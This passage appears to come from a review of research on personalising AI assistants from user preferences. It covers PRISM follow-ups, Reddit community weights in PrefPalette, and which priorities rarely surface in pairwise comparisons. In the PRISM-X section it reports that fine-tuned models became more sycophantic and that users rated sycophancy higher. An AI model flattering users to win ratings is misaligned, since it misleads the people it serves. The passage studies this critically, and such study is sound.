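Other attempts to learn personal preferences from PRISM have had similar trouble. *EXACT* (2026) reports that reward models fine-tuned on each user's own choices picked the preferred answer 54.8, 58.9 and 49.6 percent of the time with three base models, where guessing would give 50 percent. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same answers. For this reason, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes, its method, which learns from similarities between users, couldn't use the original data.

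Asking everyone the same well-chosen questions might be more efficient. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent tried to predict people's decisions about risk from either their descriptions of their preferences or their earlier choices. The choices worked better on average, and answers to two suitable questions were enough to predict as well as the descriptions did. An assistant would probably need more than two, because preferences about AI responses are more complex than preferences about risk. More data may not make stated priorities more useful, however. Chen and colleagues cite *LiteraryTaste*, in which stated preferences were of limited use even though 60 readers each judged 100 pairs of creative texts.

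### Personalised training two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back about two years later to try models trained on their own ratings. The 530 people who returned talked to four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences together
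- a personalised version, which also learned a small set of numbers representing each participant
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

None of these versions used separate attribute scores. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personalised version 5.78 points above the ordinary model and the version trained on everyone's preferences 4.33 points above it. About three quarters of the personalised version's improvement therefore came from training on everyone's preferences. The 1.46-point difference between the two was statistically significant but small. The version with a description in its prompt scored 3.61 points below the ordinary model, largely because its answers were shorter.

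Changes in what people wanted are unlikely to explain the small personal gain. In 2023, each participant wrote a description of how an AI should behave. When they saw it again, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but most also declined the chance to edit them.

Fine-tuning strengthened some traits that people reward but may not ask for. A judge model rated both fine-tuned versions half a point more sycophantic than the other two on a 1 to 10 scale. They were also more likely to act like a friend than a tool. After adjusting for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Yet in the original survey, some participants had asked for an AI that would challenge their views. A developer who follows people's ratings could therefore produce an assistant those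 people would not have described as ideal.

Asking people about their preferences may be worthwhile even if it adds little accuracy. Participants found personalisation more acceptable when it used preferences they had given deliberately, through ratings or statements (an average of 74.2 out of 100), than when a system inferred them from sources such as chat history (52.5).

### Weights for communities

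A typical PRISM participant compared only about 30 pairs of first answers, while a busy forum can supply thousands of comparisons. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used votes from 45 Reddit communities to learn how much 19 attributes mattered in each. Nine attributes concern style, such as humour, politeness and verbosity. The other ten are broad values, such as security, tradition and achievement.

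A 405-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote comments at five levels of each attribute while trying to keep everything else the same, and small models learned to recognise the attributes from these rewrites. For supportiveness, the versions of one comment ranged from hostile to very encouraging. A preference model then learned which attributes to use for a given post and comment. Verbosity had a high weight in AskHistorians, a forum known for thorough answers, while sarcasm and directness mattered most in MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following bad orders to the letter.

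PrefPalette picked the comment with more votes 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues report this as a 46.6 percent improvement, which is the relative gain. But GPT-4o had no training on these communities. A trained model without the attributes reached 83.7 percent, so the attributes added only 1.2 percentage points. Adding posting times improved a simpler model by 2.8 points, which shows how much Reddit votes depend on things other than a comment's quality.

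The weights can't be negative, so a high weight for sarcasm means that the model uses information about sarcasm, not necessarily that the community likes it. In a check on AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation, which had high weights, had correlations of 0.12 and 0.10 with people's votes, while security and power, which had low weights, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. The order is what the model predicted, but for every attribute except verbosity, the check used only 100 pairs of comments, so a correlation of 0.10 could easily be chance.

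Group weights may still be a useful compromise when personal weights are too hard to estimate. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted separate weights to readers of creative writing and found two clusters. General readers mostly fell into one cluster, while a group that included literature students was spread across both. The paper formed these clusters from readers' judgements alone. This may be a better way to form groups than demographics, which made predictions worse in PRISM.

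### Priorities that rarely come up in comparisons

Even if stated priorities are poor predictors of choices, they can reveal concerns that choices don't. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, compared the reasons that HelpSteer2 annotators gave for preferring one response with what PRISM participants wrote before using any models. They counted how often each set of texts contained keywords for six themes:

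| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM survey |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Bell and colleagues argue that people comparing responses rarely mention problems that the models already avoid. If neither response is dangerous, safety can't explain the choice, even though it would matter a great deal if one were. Weights fitted to such pairs could therefore be too low for rare but serious failures.

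The comparison doesn't show that the same people changed their priorities. The two groups had different tasks. The PRISM participants described principles for all situations, which invites broad words such as "fair". Keyword counts also miss concerns that people express in other ways.

The researchers wrote a list of ten principles for an AI, five from annotators' reasons and five from the PRISM survey. They also made a list of the same length from HelpSteer2 choices alone. Of 51 people who compared the lists, 41 preferred the combined list for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. All 70 answers that gave safety, ethics or fairness as a reason favoured the combined list. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the two lists did about equally well, so people may have cared less about the quality of each principle than about which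 concerns the list covered.
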